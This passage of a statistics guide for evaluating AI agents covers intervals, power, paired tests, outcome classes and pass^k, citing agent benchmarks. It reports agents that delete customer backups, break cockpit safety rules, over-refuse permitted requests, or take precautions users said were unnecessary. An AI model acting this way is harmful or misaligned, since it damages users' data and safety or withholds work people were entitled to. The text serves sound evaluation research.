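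Using the wrong formula can lead to the same mistake. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), participants took poems by people for human work 81 times in 150, and poems by a model 78 times in 150. The paper gives the interval for the difference as l₁ − u₂ to u₁ − l₂ and attributes this formula to Newcombe, but it is the overlap check in another form. Here it gives −0.14 to 0.18, while Newcombe's actual formula gives −0.09 to 0.13. Both intervals include zero, so the conclusion doesn't change, but the paper's formula could have missed a real difference of moderate size.

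*Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* handles both points well. It warns against using interval overlap to compare models, and it uses Newcombe's method for differences between examination years, where the questions differ and the samples are separate.

### How many trials a comparison needs

The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. With n trials per condition, the observed difference has a standard error of

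s = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed about 1.96s. Observed differences scatter around the true difference δ, and 80% of them are larger than δ − 0.84s. For 80% power, then, δ − 0.84s must equal 1.96s, so δ must be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/δ².

For rates of 0.5 and 0.7, this is 7.85 × 0.46/0.04, or about 90 trials per condition.

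| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 17 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 91 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 291 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 385 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 432 |

Halving the difference between conditions roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. The same formula gives about 280 trials per condition for a safeguard that cuts the rate of an unsafe act from 5% to 1%, though the normal approximation is rough at rates this low.

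Besides missing real gains, small comparisons can exaggerate the gains they detect. With ten trials per condition and true success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, Newcombe's interval for the gain lies entirely above zero only about 13% of the time. This happens only when the observed gain is at least 0.4, twice the true gain. A team that publishes only the significant results from such comparisons will exaggerate every improvement it reports.

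### The same tasks under both conditions

When both conditions attempt the same tasks once each, tasks that both solve or both fail don't favour either condition, so McNemar's test uses only the discordant tasks, which one condition solves and the other doesn't. Let b be the number that only the baseline solves and c the number that only the treatment solves. If the treatment has no effect on any task, each discordant task is equally likely to count towards b or c.

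The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the coin is fair. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, give the exact two-sided formula,

p-value = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i)/2^(b + c), summed over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c,

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of b + c. If all the discordant tasks favour the treatment, the p-value is 2/2^c. Five such tasks give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so no comparison with fewer than six discordant tasks can reach the 5% level, however many tasks it includes.

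Suppose a benchmark has n = 100 tasks. The baseline solves 60 and the treatment 70, with b = 5 tasks that only the baseline solves and c = 15 that only the treatment solves. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.041. The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √19/100, or 4.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from 1.5 to 18.5 points. Newcombe's formula for independent samples, which ignores the pairing, would give an interval from −3 to 23 points. That interval includes zero, so a tester who used it would miss the improvement.

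Newcombe also devised an interval for paired rates. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses it when two models score the same texts, and uses the interval for independent rates when the texts come from separate samples.

Pairing doesn't make a small effect detectable in a noisy comparison. In the two identical ComponentBench sweeps described earlier, 24 tasks changed in each direction, so the p-value is 1. If a new prompt had fixed ten more of the 278 tasks, the split would have been 34 to 24 and the p-value about 0.24.

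### Several trials of each task

If a tester runs five trials per task under each condition and pairs baseline and treatment trials by number, the p-value from McNemar's test on all the pairs can depend on how the trials were numbered. The third trial under one condition usually has nothing in common with the third trial under the other except its number. Renumbering the trials can change how many pairs are discordant, while c − b stays the same. One numbering could give six discordant pairs that all favour the treatment, with a p-value of 0.031. Another numbering of the same results could give ten in favour and four against, with a p-value of 0.18.

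Two trials are truly matched if they share something that affects the result, such as a random seed for the environment or a time slot on a busy server. Gan and colleagues matched trials by task and seed when they tested small agents on MiniWoB, a set of short tasks on simulated web pages. The seed fixes the page and its correct answer, and every version of the agent was tested on the same 55 combinations of task and seed.

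Even properly matched pairs are not independent if they come from the same task, because they tend to favour the same condition. When Gan and colleagues increased the number of seeds to 25, one version beat the baseline by 5.1 points, with a McNemar p-value of 0.001. The test counted 275 pairs from only 11 tasks, and an interval computed by resampling whole tasks extended down to zero. They then trained the same version six times with different seeds, and it averaged 49.7%, compared with 49.1% for the baseline.

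A safer analysis reduces each task to one number, the treatment's success rate on that task minus the baseline's. The numbering of the trials no longer matters. With n tasks and m trials per task and condition, the mean of these differences has variance

D/n + (W₁ + W₂)/(nm),

where D is the variance of the true effect across tasks, and W₁ and W₂ are the within-task variances under the two conditions. The variance in difficulty between tasks, B, has dropped out.

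More repeats therefore narrow the margin of error for a comparison more than for a single success rate. Suppose both conditions have the within-task variance of the earlier 50-task example, 0.064, and the true effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. The margin for the difference is then ±10.3 points with one trial per task and condition, ±5.2 with five and ±3.5 with twenty. The margin for generalised accuracy barely changed between five and twenty trials.

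### Bootstraps and sign flips

A tester can divide the standard deviation of the differences by √n and use the result in the usual normal formula. Two other methods don't assume a normal distribution.

The paired bootstrap draws n tasks at random with replacement and averages the per-task differences between the two conditions. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

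The sign-flip test, a kind of permutation test, measures how surprising the result would be if the change had no effect. The labels "baseline" and "treatment" would then be interchangeable on every task, so each task's difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test computes the average difference for every possible combination of signs, or for a large random sample of them. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With a single trial per task and condition, this is the same as McNemar's exact test.

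Both methods treat the task as the unit, so they support claims about tasks of the same kind. For a claim about only the tasks in the benchmark, the tester should hold the tasks fixed and resample or shuffle the trials within each one.

The two methods can disagree, as they did in *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026). *FIRE* studied policies that step in when an agent reaches a state that has led to failures before. For example, an agent may start a server, check that it works and stop, but the server then shuts down when the agent's session ends. The policy tells the agent to restart the server so that it keeps running after the session, then test it again. As a control, a sham policy interrupted the agent at the same moments with generic advice to review its work.

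On 14 tasks with two attempts each, the agent succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the real policies and 10 of 28 with the sham, a difference of 25.0 percentage points. The bootstrap interval ran from 7.1 to 46.4 points, which excludes zero, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.061. Agarwal and Jain had chosen this as their main comparison in advance. They report both figures and call the effect large but not settled.

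A smaller test in the same paper shows the disagreement more clearly. With a policy for keeping servers running, the strongest model tested went from 7 successes in 21 attempts to 19 in 21, across seven tasks. Five tasks improved and two stayed the same. Since no task got worse, no bootstrap sample can have an average change below zero, and almost none has an average of exactly zero, so the bootstrap interval excludes zero. The sign-flip test has only five differences to flip, so its p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.063. The sign-flip result deserves more weight here because the bootstrap treats the observed tasks as representative of all tasks, including the absence of any that got worse, and seven tasks are too few to assume that safely.

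The logs also support the main result. The agent showed the behaviour that the policies were meant to produce in 22 of 24 attempts with the real policies, and in 11 to 14 of 24 under each of the other conditions. The text of the policies therefore probably changed what the agent did, though the size of the gain remains uncertain. Both researchers co-founded the company that develops the software behind the policies.

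### Thirty trials on ten tasks

*AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. The AstronOS system keeps an official record of a job's current state so that a new model session can continue from it. The researchers had a model plan a software update by deciding which changes to include and in what order. They ran ten of these planning tasks three times under each of five conditions. The model passed 28 of 30 trials with AstronOS and 15 of 30 when it had to reread the original material.

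The difference between the two conditions is 43.3 points. Newcombe's formula, which treats all 60 trials as independent, gives an interval from 21 to 61 points. Nie and colleagues instead resampled the ten tasks, keeping the three repeats of each together, and got an interval from 10.0 to 76.7 points.

Most of that width comes from the mix of tasks. On the five tasks that supplied all the material at once, AstronOS passed 14 of 15 trials and rereading passed all 15. On the five that supplied it in three steps, each in a new session, AstronOS again passed 14 of 15, but rereading passed none. The average of 43.3 points matches the result for neither kind of task and depends on the researchers' choice of five of each. A suite of only three-step tasks would have shown a gain of 93 points.

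A sign-flip test on the ten task differences gives a p-value of 0.063, the same as for five improved tasks out of seven. The evidence for a gain on the five three-step tasks is still very strong. If the condition made no difference on those tasks, shuffling the trials within each task would put that many of the successes on the AstronOS side about once in 800,000 attempts. But the evidence for a gain in three-step planning in general is thin, because one template generated all five tasks. Nie and colleagues say that ten tasks from two templates cannot support claims about software development at large.

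Statistics also can't identify which part of AstronOS helped, because it differed from the other conditions in keeping a record, in how it packaged the material, and in having an extra step before the last session.

### An effect that recurs in every repeat

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used many more tasks to study whether coding agents take precautions that the available facts make unnecessary. Each of its 200 tasks has two versions that differ by one fact. In one version of a task, for example, the user adds, "I will add the tests myself." An agent that writes tests anyway has ignored that fact. The researchers ran eight agents three times on both versions of every task, for 9,600 trials, and a language model checked whether the agent took the precaution in each trial.

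Claude Opus 5 took the precaution in 78.7% of trials without the fact and 58.7% of trials with it, a reduction of 20.0 points. In the three repeats taken separately, the reduction was 21.0, 19.5 and 19.5 points. The estimates varied more for most agents. In six of the eight, the highest and lowest differed by at least 5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the three estimates were 34.5, 34.0 and 26.0 points.

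The 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 13.0 to 27.0 points, much wider than the spread of the three repeats. Luo and colleagues averaged the repeats for each task and then resampled whole tasks, so the interval includes the uncertainty from using only 200 tasks. The spread of the repeats does not include that uncertainty, because all three used the same tasks.

The paper's p-values fit its intervals poorly. For GPT-5.5, the reduction is 19.7 points, with an interval from 12.9 to 26.5. That estimate is more than five standard errors from zero, so one would expect an adjusted p-value much smaller than the reported 0.012. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the conclusion, since both figures point to a real effect.

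### Comparing whole sweeps

When a tester repeats an entire benchmark, each sweep gives one score, and the scores under two conditions can be compared directly. If a single sweep has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n sweeps has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The same reasoning as for single tasks then gives

n = 2 × 7.85 × σ²/δ².

Bjarnason and colleagues use this calculation for SWE-bench Verified. At σ = 1.5 points, the median in their experiment, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 15.7 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, or 9 sweeps per agent. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes 35.3, or 36 sweeps per agent, which is 36,000 trials for two agents because each sweep has 500 tasks. Detecting the same 1-point gain would take 8 sweeps per agent at the lowest standard deviation they observed, 0.7 points, and 51 at the highest, 1.8 points.

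These numbers hold only if the tester already knows σ. This matters most for large gains, where the formula gives only one or two sweeps. One sweep gives no estimate of σ and two give a very poor one, so a tester who runs so few has to take σ from earlier experiments with a similar agent. The calculation also applies only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, because every sweep repeats them.

Lodha and colleagues compared three ways to manage an agent's record of its earlier steps, running five sweeps of the same 50 hotel bills with each method. They did not run a statistical test, but argued that both gains were large compared with the standard deviations of the sweeps and that the pooled Wilson intervals for the second and third methods didn't overlap. The sweep scores can be used to check this comparison.

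That argument is weak for the gain from the first method to the second, which was 8.0 points, because the second method's sweeps had a standard deviation of 8.2. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.10 for this gain and about 0.025 for the further gain of 12.6 points. The total gain of 20.6 points is beyond reasonable doubt for these bills. Judging how far the gains extend to other hotel bills would require a paired analysis of the 50 bills.

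### Running the conditions side by side

None of these calculations can correct for another change that happens at the same time as the one under test. If a team runs all the baseline trials on Monday and all the treatment trials on Tuesday, a model update or a slower server on Tuesday will look like an effect of the treatment.

Interleaving the conditions makes slow changes in the provider's service affect them all about equally. The tester divides the experiment into blocks and runs every condition once in each block, in a random or balanced order. Trials from the same block also share a time slot, which gives the tester a reason to match them.

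Nie and colleagues did this for three of their five conditions, using each of the six possible orders in five blocks. They ran the other two conditions, a written summary and a structured record of earlier decisions, later in a separate batch. They treat comparisons with those two as descriptive because the model provider could have changed something in between.

Interleaving can break down during an experiment. Agarwal and Jain randomised the order of their conditions, but the provider's rate limits stopped many trials in the second round. In the final results for that round, 25 of the 30 baseline trials were original trials, while all 30 sham trials and 29 of the 30 real-policy trials came from a first recovery batch. Nearly all the trials in the main comparison, real policies against sham, therefore came from the same batch, but the comparison with the baseline was more exposed to changes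 over time.

### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no difference. A team that tries 18 ineffective changes has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. It will also tend to overestimate the best of the 18, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

Gan and colleagues compared 18 training runs with the agent they started from, which succeeded in 49.1% of trials. The best two reached 52.7%, with McNemar p-values of 0.50 and 0.69. The researchers note that even this small gain is biased upwards, since they picked it as the best of 18. They then trained the most promising version six more times, which was a good response because the luck that influenced their choice does not affect the new results.

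Another response is to adjust the p-values. Holm's method sorts k p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by k, the next by k − 1, and so on, without letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less. Luo and colleagues applied the method to their eight agents, and all eight effects remained significant.

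In Agarwal and Jain's experiment, the real policies also beat the condition without any policy, by 21.4 points (p = 0.032). This p-value is below 0.05, unlike the main comparison's 0.061, but it is the smallest of four from comparing the real policies with alternatives on these tasks, and Holm's method would raise it to 0.13. Researchers can avoid this adjustment by choosing one main comparison in advance and keeping to it even if the result disappoints them, as Agarwal and Jain did.

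### Showing that a change makes no difference

Developers sometimes hope to find no difference, for example when they replace a model with a cheaper one. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't establish that there is no difference, since a comparison with very few trials will nearly always produce a p-value that high.

An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest difference that the developer would consider unimportant. The usual version runs two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the new condition is worse by at least the margin, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the two conditions count as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

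Gan and colleagues tested whether the five strongest versions of their agent were equivalent to the starting agent within a margin of 5 points. Four were, with intervals such as −2.7 to 4.1 points. The interval for the fifth ran from 0 to 15 points, which is consistent with both no effect and a large gain. Each interval is based on 275 trials, but these covered only 11 tasks, so the intervals are less reliable than one would expect from the number of trials.

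Showing that two conditions are equivalent takes many trials. If the true success rate on a single task is 50% under both conditions, an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 5 percentage points of each other requires about 1,700 trials per condition. If the true rate is 90%, it requires about 620.

A developer who only needs to know that a cheaper model isn't much worse can run just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use it to compare new antibiotics with established ones. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recalculated 216 such comparisons with five interval formulas. The simple Wald interval showed non-inferiority in 170 of them and Newcombe's in 165, so the choice of formula changed few conclusions. Those intervals were typically about 13 points wide, but with ten trials per condition the interval is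 several times wider and the choice of formula matters more. The developer should choose both the formula and the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can make almost any loss look acceptable.

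## When trials fall into different outcome classes

The comparisons so far count every trial as either a success or a failure. That is enough to estimate how often an agent fails, but it does not distinguish harmless failures from those that destroy data.

Suppose two agents each try ten times to free up space on a server by deleting old log files, and each succeeds five times. In its five failures, the first agent deletes nothing and asks a person for help. The second asks for help in three of its failures and deletes customer backups in the other two. Both agents have a success rate of 50%, with a Wilson interval from 24% to 76%, but most server owners would prefer the first.

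An outcome class is the kind of result a trial ends in, such as a success or a safe stop. A cell (all trials of one task under one condition) shows outcome-class instability when its trials end in different classes.

### Choosing the classes

Every trial should belong to exactly one class, so the classes must not overlap and must cover every possible ending. For the server task, a tester might use success, wrong result, safe stop, unsafe action and runtime error. Runtime errors, covered in the next section, are trials that end abnormally, for example in a crash.

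Some trials fit two outcome classes. An agent can delete all the old logs and a backup as well, so the tester needs a rule about which class takes priority. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to safety. It tests agents in a simulated cockpit with emergencies such as an engine failure or an electrical fire. A trial succeeds only if the agent reaches every goal without ever breaking a safety rule, and returning a switch to its proper position later does not cancel the violation. In 20 of 2,628 trials, the agent reached every goal but broke a safety rule, and a grader that checked only the final state of the cockpit would have counted those trials as successes. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight task shows the same danger, since the seven highest-scoring trials all broke the rules.

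Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks, or 219 trials per model. Two of the models had almost the same success rate but failed in different ways. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| Model | Success | Safe but incomplete | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 130 | 88 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 129 | 69 | 21 |

The correct class can also depend on what the agent had permission to do. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use business tools over long conversations. It classes a refusal as correct if the policy forbade the request and as an over-refusal if the policy permitted it. Its other classes are safe completion, unsafe completion and "indeterminate", which covers runtime failures.

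Since the classes do not overlap, their shares of the same trials cannot add up to more than 100%, so readers can check a published table by adding them. In the preliminary results for BLINDSPOT, Llama-3.3-70B safely completes 97% of its benign trials and over-refuses in 10%. Rounding cannot explain a total of 107%, so at least one figure must be wrong or use a different definition from the paper's.

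The tester should also fix the classes before seeing the results, because merging or splitting them afterwards can make the same responses look more or less stable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small chat models, collected 20 responses to each request from each model, and had another model label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. With these three labels, an average of 24.9% of requests received responses with different labels. The share fell to 17.8% when partial compliance was counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal.

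### Measures of instability

The simplest measure for a single cell is the modal share, the proportion of trials that end in the most common class. Larsen calls it the Safety Stability Index. For both the careful agent and the risky agent, it is 5/10, or 0.50.

Pairwise disagreement is the proportion of pairs of trials that end in different classes. If n trials include n_c trials of class c, it equals

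1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1)/(n(n − 1)),

with the sum taken over all classes. The term n_c(n_c − 1) counts the ordered pairs that agree on class c, and n(n − 1) counts all ordered pairs. The risky agent has five successes, three safe stops and two unsafe actions, so 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 of its 90 ordered pairs agree and its pairwise disagreement is 62/90, or 0.69. For the careful agent, 40 of 90 pairs agree and the disagreement is 0.56.

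| Agent | Success | Safe stop | Unsafe action | Modal share | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Risky | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Destructive | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The destructive agent, which deletes backups every time it fails, gets the same scores as the careful one because both measures depend only on how evenly the trials are spread over the classes. A reader also needs the count for each class to know what kind of instability the agent has.

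Many papers report the flip rate for a whole benchmark, which is the share of cells whose trials do not all end in the same class. The flip rate is easy to understand, but it counts a cell where one trial in twenty differs the same as a cell that splits evenly.

### What a few trials miss

The flip rate also depends on the number of trials. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its trials and acts unsafely in the other 10%, three trials will all end the same way with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. A tester who runs three trials will therefore usually conclude that the agent is stable.

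| Trials | Chance that a 90/10 cell looks stable | Chance that a 50/50 cell looks stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 12% | under 0.001% |

A tester needs 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one result from a class that occurs 10% of the time. Flip rates are not comparable between studies with different numbers of trials, because running more trials will turn up more flips in the same agent.

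The modal share has a similar problem. With an even split between two classes it should be 0.50, but the observed share cannot fall below that, so it is too high on average. It averages 0.75 over three trials, 0.69 over five and 0.59 over twenty. Pairwise disagreement does not have this bias. Each pair of trials gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that two trials differ, so the average is the same for any number of trials, although an estimate from only three is still very imprecise.

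Repeated trials in the BLINDSPOT experiment revealed unsafe behaviour that single trials had missed. Asif and colleagues tested each combination of scenario and attack type up to ten times and counted the combinations with at least one unsafe completion.

| Trials per combination | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 42% |
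| 10 | 11% | 18% | 51% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single trial would show no failure in nearly three quarters of the combinations that failed at least once in ten trials. The model's chance of an unsafe completion stayed at about 3% per trial, so more combinations failed because there were more trials, not because the model became less safe with repetition.

If every combination had a 3% chance of failing in each trial, about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰) would fail at least once in ten trials. Only 11% did, which implies that the risk is concentrated in a minority of combinations that fail repeatedly, while most fail rarely or never.

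### pass@k and pass^k

Asif and colleagues' measure, which they call Fail@k, applies to unsafe completions a calculation that other evaluations apply to successes. The probability that at least one of k trials succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. For a cell with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.5, three attempts produce at least one success 87.5% of the time and three successes 12.5% of the time.

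The tester has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trials. Suppose c of n trials succeeded. One could put c/n in place of p, but that makes pass^k too high on average and pass@k too low. A better method imagines drawing k of the n recorded trials without replacement:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For five successes in ten trials, there are 120 ways to choose three trials. Ten of these contain only successes and ten contain only failures, so pass^3 is 10/120, or 8.3%, and pass@3 is 91.7%. The method needs at least k trials, and an estimate with k close to n is very noisy because it relies on a few highly overlapping groups.

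The same formula gives the chance that a harmful class appears. The risky agent acted unsafely in two of ten trials. Of the 120 possible groups of three trials, 56 contain no unsafe action, so the estimated chance of at least one unsafe action in three attempts is 53%.

A high pass@k is useful to someone who can check every result and keep a good one, such as a programmer with a reliable test suite. It is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, or if a failed attempt does damage that a later success cannot undo. The owner of the server needs the old logs removed correctly every week, so they should look at pass^k.

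On a benchmark, the tester calculates pass^k for each task and averages the results. Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. For example, one agent might succeed half the time on every task, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
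| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most agents fall somewhere in between. In the cockpit simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of trials. It succeeded all three times on 53.4% of tasks, well above the pass^3 of 38% that cubing its average would give, because its successes were concentrated on tasks it could solve reliably.

The two models with nearly equal success rates also differed on pass^3. Qwen 3.7 Max succeeded in all three trials on 37 of the 73 tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 31. However, Qwen 3.7 Max had 21 unsafe trials, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had one. Because pass^3 doesn't measure whether a model fails safely, a buyer who compared the two on pass^3 alone would choose the less safe model.

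### Intervals for each class

A tester can calculate a Wilson interval for any class by counting trials in that class as successes and all other trials as failures. The table lists these intervals for the risky agent, covering all five classes that the tester fixed in advance.

| Class | Trials out of 10 | 95% Wilson interval | Simultaneous 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 24% to 76% | 18% to 82% |
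| Safe stop | 3 | 11% to 60% | 8% to 68% |
| Unsafe action | 2 | 6% to 51% | 4% to 60% |
| Wrong result | 0 | 0% to 28% | 0% to 40% |
| Runtime error | 0 | 0% to 28% | 0% to 40% |

Each ordinary 95% interval has roughly a 5% chance of missing the true rate. With five intervals, the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 25%, so a reader who picks out the most striking entry in the column has less protection against error than "95%" suggests. Simultaneous intervals are designed to contain all five true rates at once in 95% of repetitions.

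The last column uses the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the classes. Each interval then has a confidence level of 99%, so Wilson's formula uses z = 2.58 instead of 1.96. The method works even though the class rates are related (they must add up to 1), because the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The intervals tend to be slightly wider than necessary and, like other Wilson intervals, are less reliable for rates close to 0 or 1.

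A tester who decides in advance to test only one class does not need simultaneous intervals. For example, a safety team that only wants to bound the rate of unsafe actions can use a single interval or the exact upper bound described earlier.

As described earlier, ten trials without an unsafe action are still consistent with an unsafe-action rate of up to 28%. These counts therefore suggest that the risky agent is more dangerous than the careful one, but they are far from proving it.

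A safeguard that turned every unsafe action into a safe stop would also leave the success rate unchanged, so testers should compare the rates of unsafe actions to see its benefit. If the safeguard reduced unsafe actions from two in ten trials to none in ten, Newcombe's interval for the change would run from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 11, and the team would need many more trials before relying on the safeguard.

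### Refusals that change

Larsen's experiment measures how often refusals change when a model receives the same request repeatedly. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered each request at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18.4% to 27.7% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. In 6.7% to 12.0% of requests, the most common label covered less than 80% of the responses.

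These figures combine variation between test conditions with variation between repeated trials under the same condition. Temperature is part of the test condition, so the 20 responses to a request come from four cells of five trials each. A model that always refused a request at temperature 0 and always complied at temperature 1.0 would count as unstable, even though it was consistent at each temperature.

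Larsen also reports each temperature separately, which isolates the variation within a cell. Between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests received more than one label across five responses at temperature 0, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Llama's flip rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6%, while Qwen 3's levelled off at about 18% from temperature 0.3 upwards. The pooled rates are higher partly because they cover several temperatures and partly because 20 responses offer more chances for a flip than five.

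Larsen estimates that a single response from Llama matches the majority label of the 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and recommends at least three responses per request when pooling temperatures. But the majority label is a questionable standard for safety. In one of his examples, a model refused a request ten times, partly complied seven times and fully complied three times. An evaluator who correctly identified the majority label, "refuse", would miss that the model fully complied in 15% of its responses.

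The study covers small chat models that write one answer and have no tools. An agent makes many decisions in a trial, and current agents run on much larger models, so the percentages may not apply to them. Labels were least stable for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and most stable for requests about self-harm, which suggests that refusals vary most where it is unclear what behaviour is acceptable.

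### Steps that an agent sometimes skips

In the cockpit simulation, which tested agents, 268 of the 876 model-task combinations (30.6%) had both successes and failures in three trials. This understates how often the outcome class varied, because a model that failed once safely and twice unsafely counts as consistent.

Many failures came from omitting steps that the agent knew how to perform. For each required step that a model omitted in a failed trial, Yuan and colleagues checked whether it had performed that step in either of its other two trials of the same task. Depending on the model, it had done so for 44% to 89% of the omitted steps. The models had to rely on their own knowledge of aviation, without the text of the emergency procedures, but lack of knowledge cannot be the main explanation for omitting a step that the same model performed in another trial.

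The researchers also read all 557 failed trials of four models and sorted them by cause. The most common label, at 54.4%, was "inconsistent execution", which mainly covers agents that skip, without explanation, a step they performed in another trial of the same scenario. If the agent did not perform or mention the step in any trial, the researchers used the label "missing critical procedural steps".

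These labels are useful for diagnosis but would make poor outcome classes, because they depend on what happened in other trials. With ten trials instead of three, some of the agents that seemed never to perform a step would probably have performed it at least once, and their earlier failures would have moved to "inconsistent execution". A tester should be able to assign a trial's outcome class from that trial's record alone.

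### Stable averages and unstable tasks

A developer might reply that none of this matters for a benchmark score, since changes on individual tasks cancel out. *Unsatz*, the test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, offers good support for that view. DeepSeek solved 18, 18 and 16 of 80 worlds in three sweeps, and Gemini solved 17, 16 and 15. Between DeepSeek's first two sweeps, 12 worlds changed result, but the total stayed at 18 because it gained six and lost six. The two identical sweeps of *ComponentBench* also had the same pass rate, although 48 of 278 tasks changed result.

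Exact ties like these involve some luck. If 48 tasks change result and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the net change has a standard deviation of about seven tasks, or 2.5 percentage points. This is still small compared with the differences between many models, so one sweep of a large benchmark is often enough to rank them.

Changes in outcome between trials cancel out less well on short benchmarks. *Unsatz* gave GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two further trials on 20 of the worlds, one from each scientific domain. Claude solved 9, 8 and 12 of them in the three trials, for scores of 45%, 40% and 60%.

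It also doesn't help someone who cares about a particular task. For these two models combined, a further trial matched the result of the first in 62 of 80 cases. The agent solved a world again in 34 of 40 cases after a first success, and in 12 of 40 cases it solved a world it had first failed. A first failure was thus weaker evidence about the next trial than a first success. The further trials also had new measurement noise in the simulated experiments, so some of the changes may have come from the data the agent received rather than its choices.

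| Model | Worlds | Average success rate | Solved at least once in three trials | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 20 | 62% | 80% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 48% | 70% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 22% | 31% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 20% | 28% | 13% |

GPT 6 Astra could accurately be said to solve either four fifths or two fifths of these 20 worlds, depending on what counts as solving a world. The average lies between the two and is the best single number for comparing models, but a scientist cannot use it to predict how often the agent will succeed on a particular world.

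Averages are also a poor way to guard against rare harm. If an unsafe action in one trial, such as deleting backups, does more harm than a hundred successes do good, gains in other trials do not make up for it, even when the totals are stable.

### Consistent and wrong

In 2026 Stephan Rabanser and colleagues proposed treating consistency as a separate dimension of an agent's reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and safety. Measuring it separately makes sense because an agent can make the same mistake every time. An agent that deleted the backups in all ten trials would be perfectly consistent, with a modal share of 1 and a pairwise disagreement of 0.

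In *Notes2Skills*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of repeated trials falling into different outcome classes. Their system turns a scientist's laboratory notes into instructions for an agent, which then decides how to handle each data file from an instrument, for example by cutting off an invalid part of a recording or flagging the file for human review. The researchers tested several versions of the system by asking for a decision on every file five times.

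On one session with 22 files, three versions each gave the same answer all five times for every file. Cohen's kappa measures how well those answers agreed with experts' decisions. It is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The three versions scored 0.09, 0.00 and 1.00.

The version with a kappa of 0.09 missed every file that needed review, while the version with a kappa of 0.00 flagged every file. The published figures imply that 20 of the 22 files did need review, so the version that flagged everything was right 91% of the time without distinguishing between files, and wrong about the two that needed a different decision. Only the third version, the full system, made the right decision on all 22. Getting the same answer in five trials, or even a hundred, could not distinguish these cases.

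Low instability makes an agent's errors easier to find and fix, but it is not evidence that the agent is right. A developer who sees the same wrong decision in every trial can reproduce it, change the instructions and quickly check whether it has gone. A failure that appears in one trial out of twenty takes far more trials to study.

### Disagreement between graders

A language model that grades trials can label the same behaviour differently from one grading to the next, so a tester may mistake a change of label for a change in the agent's behaviour.

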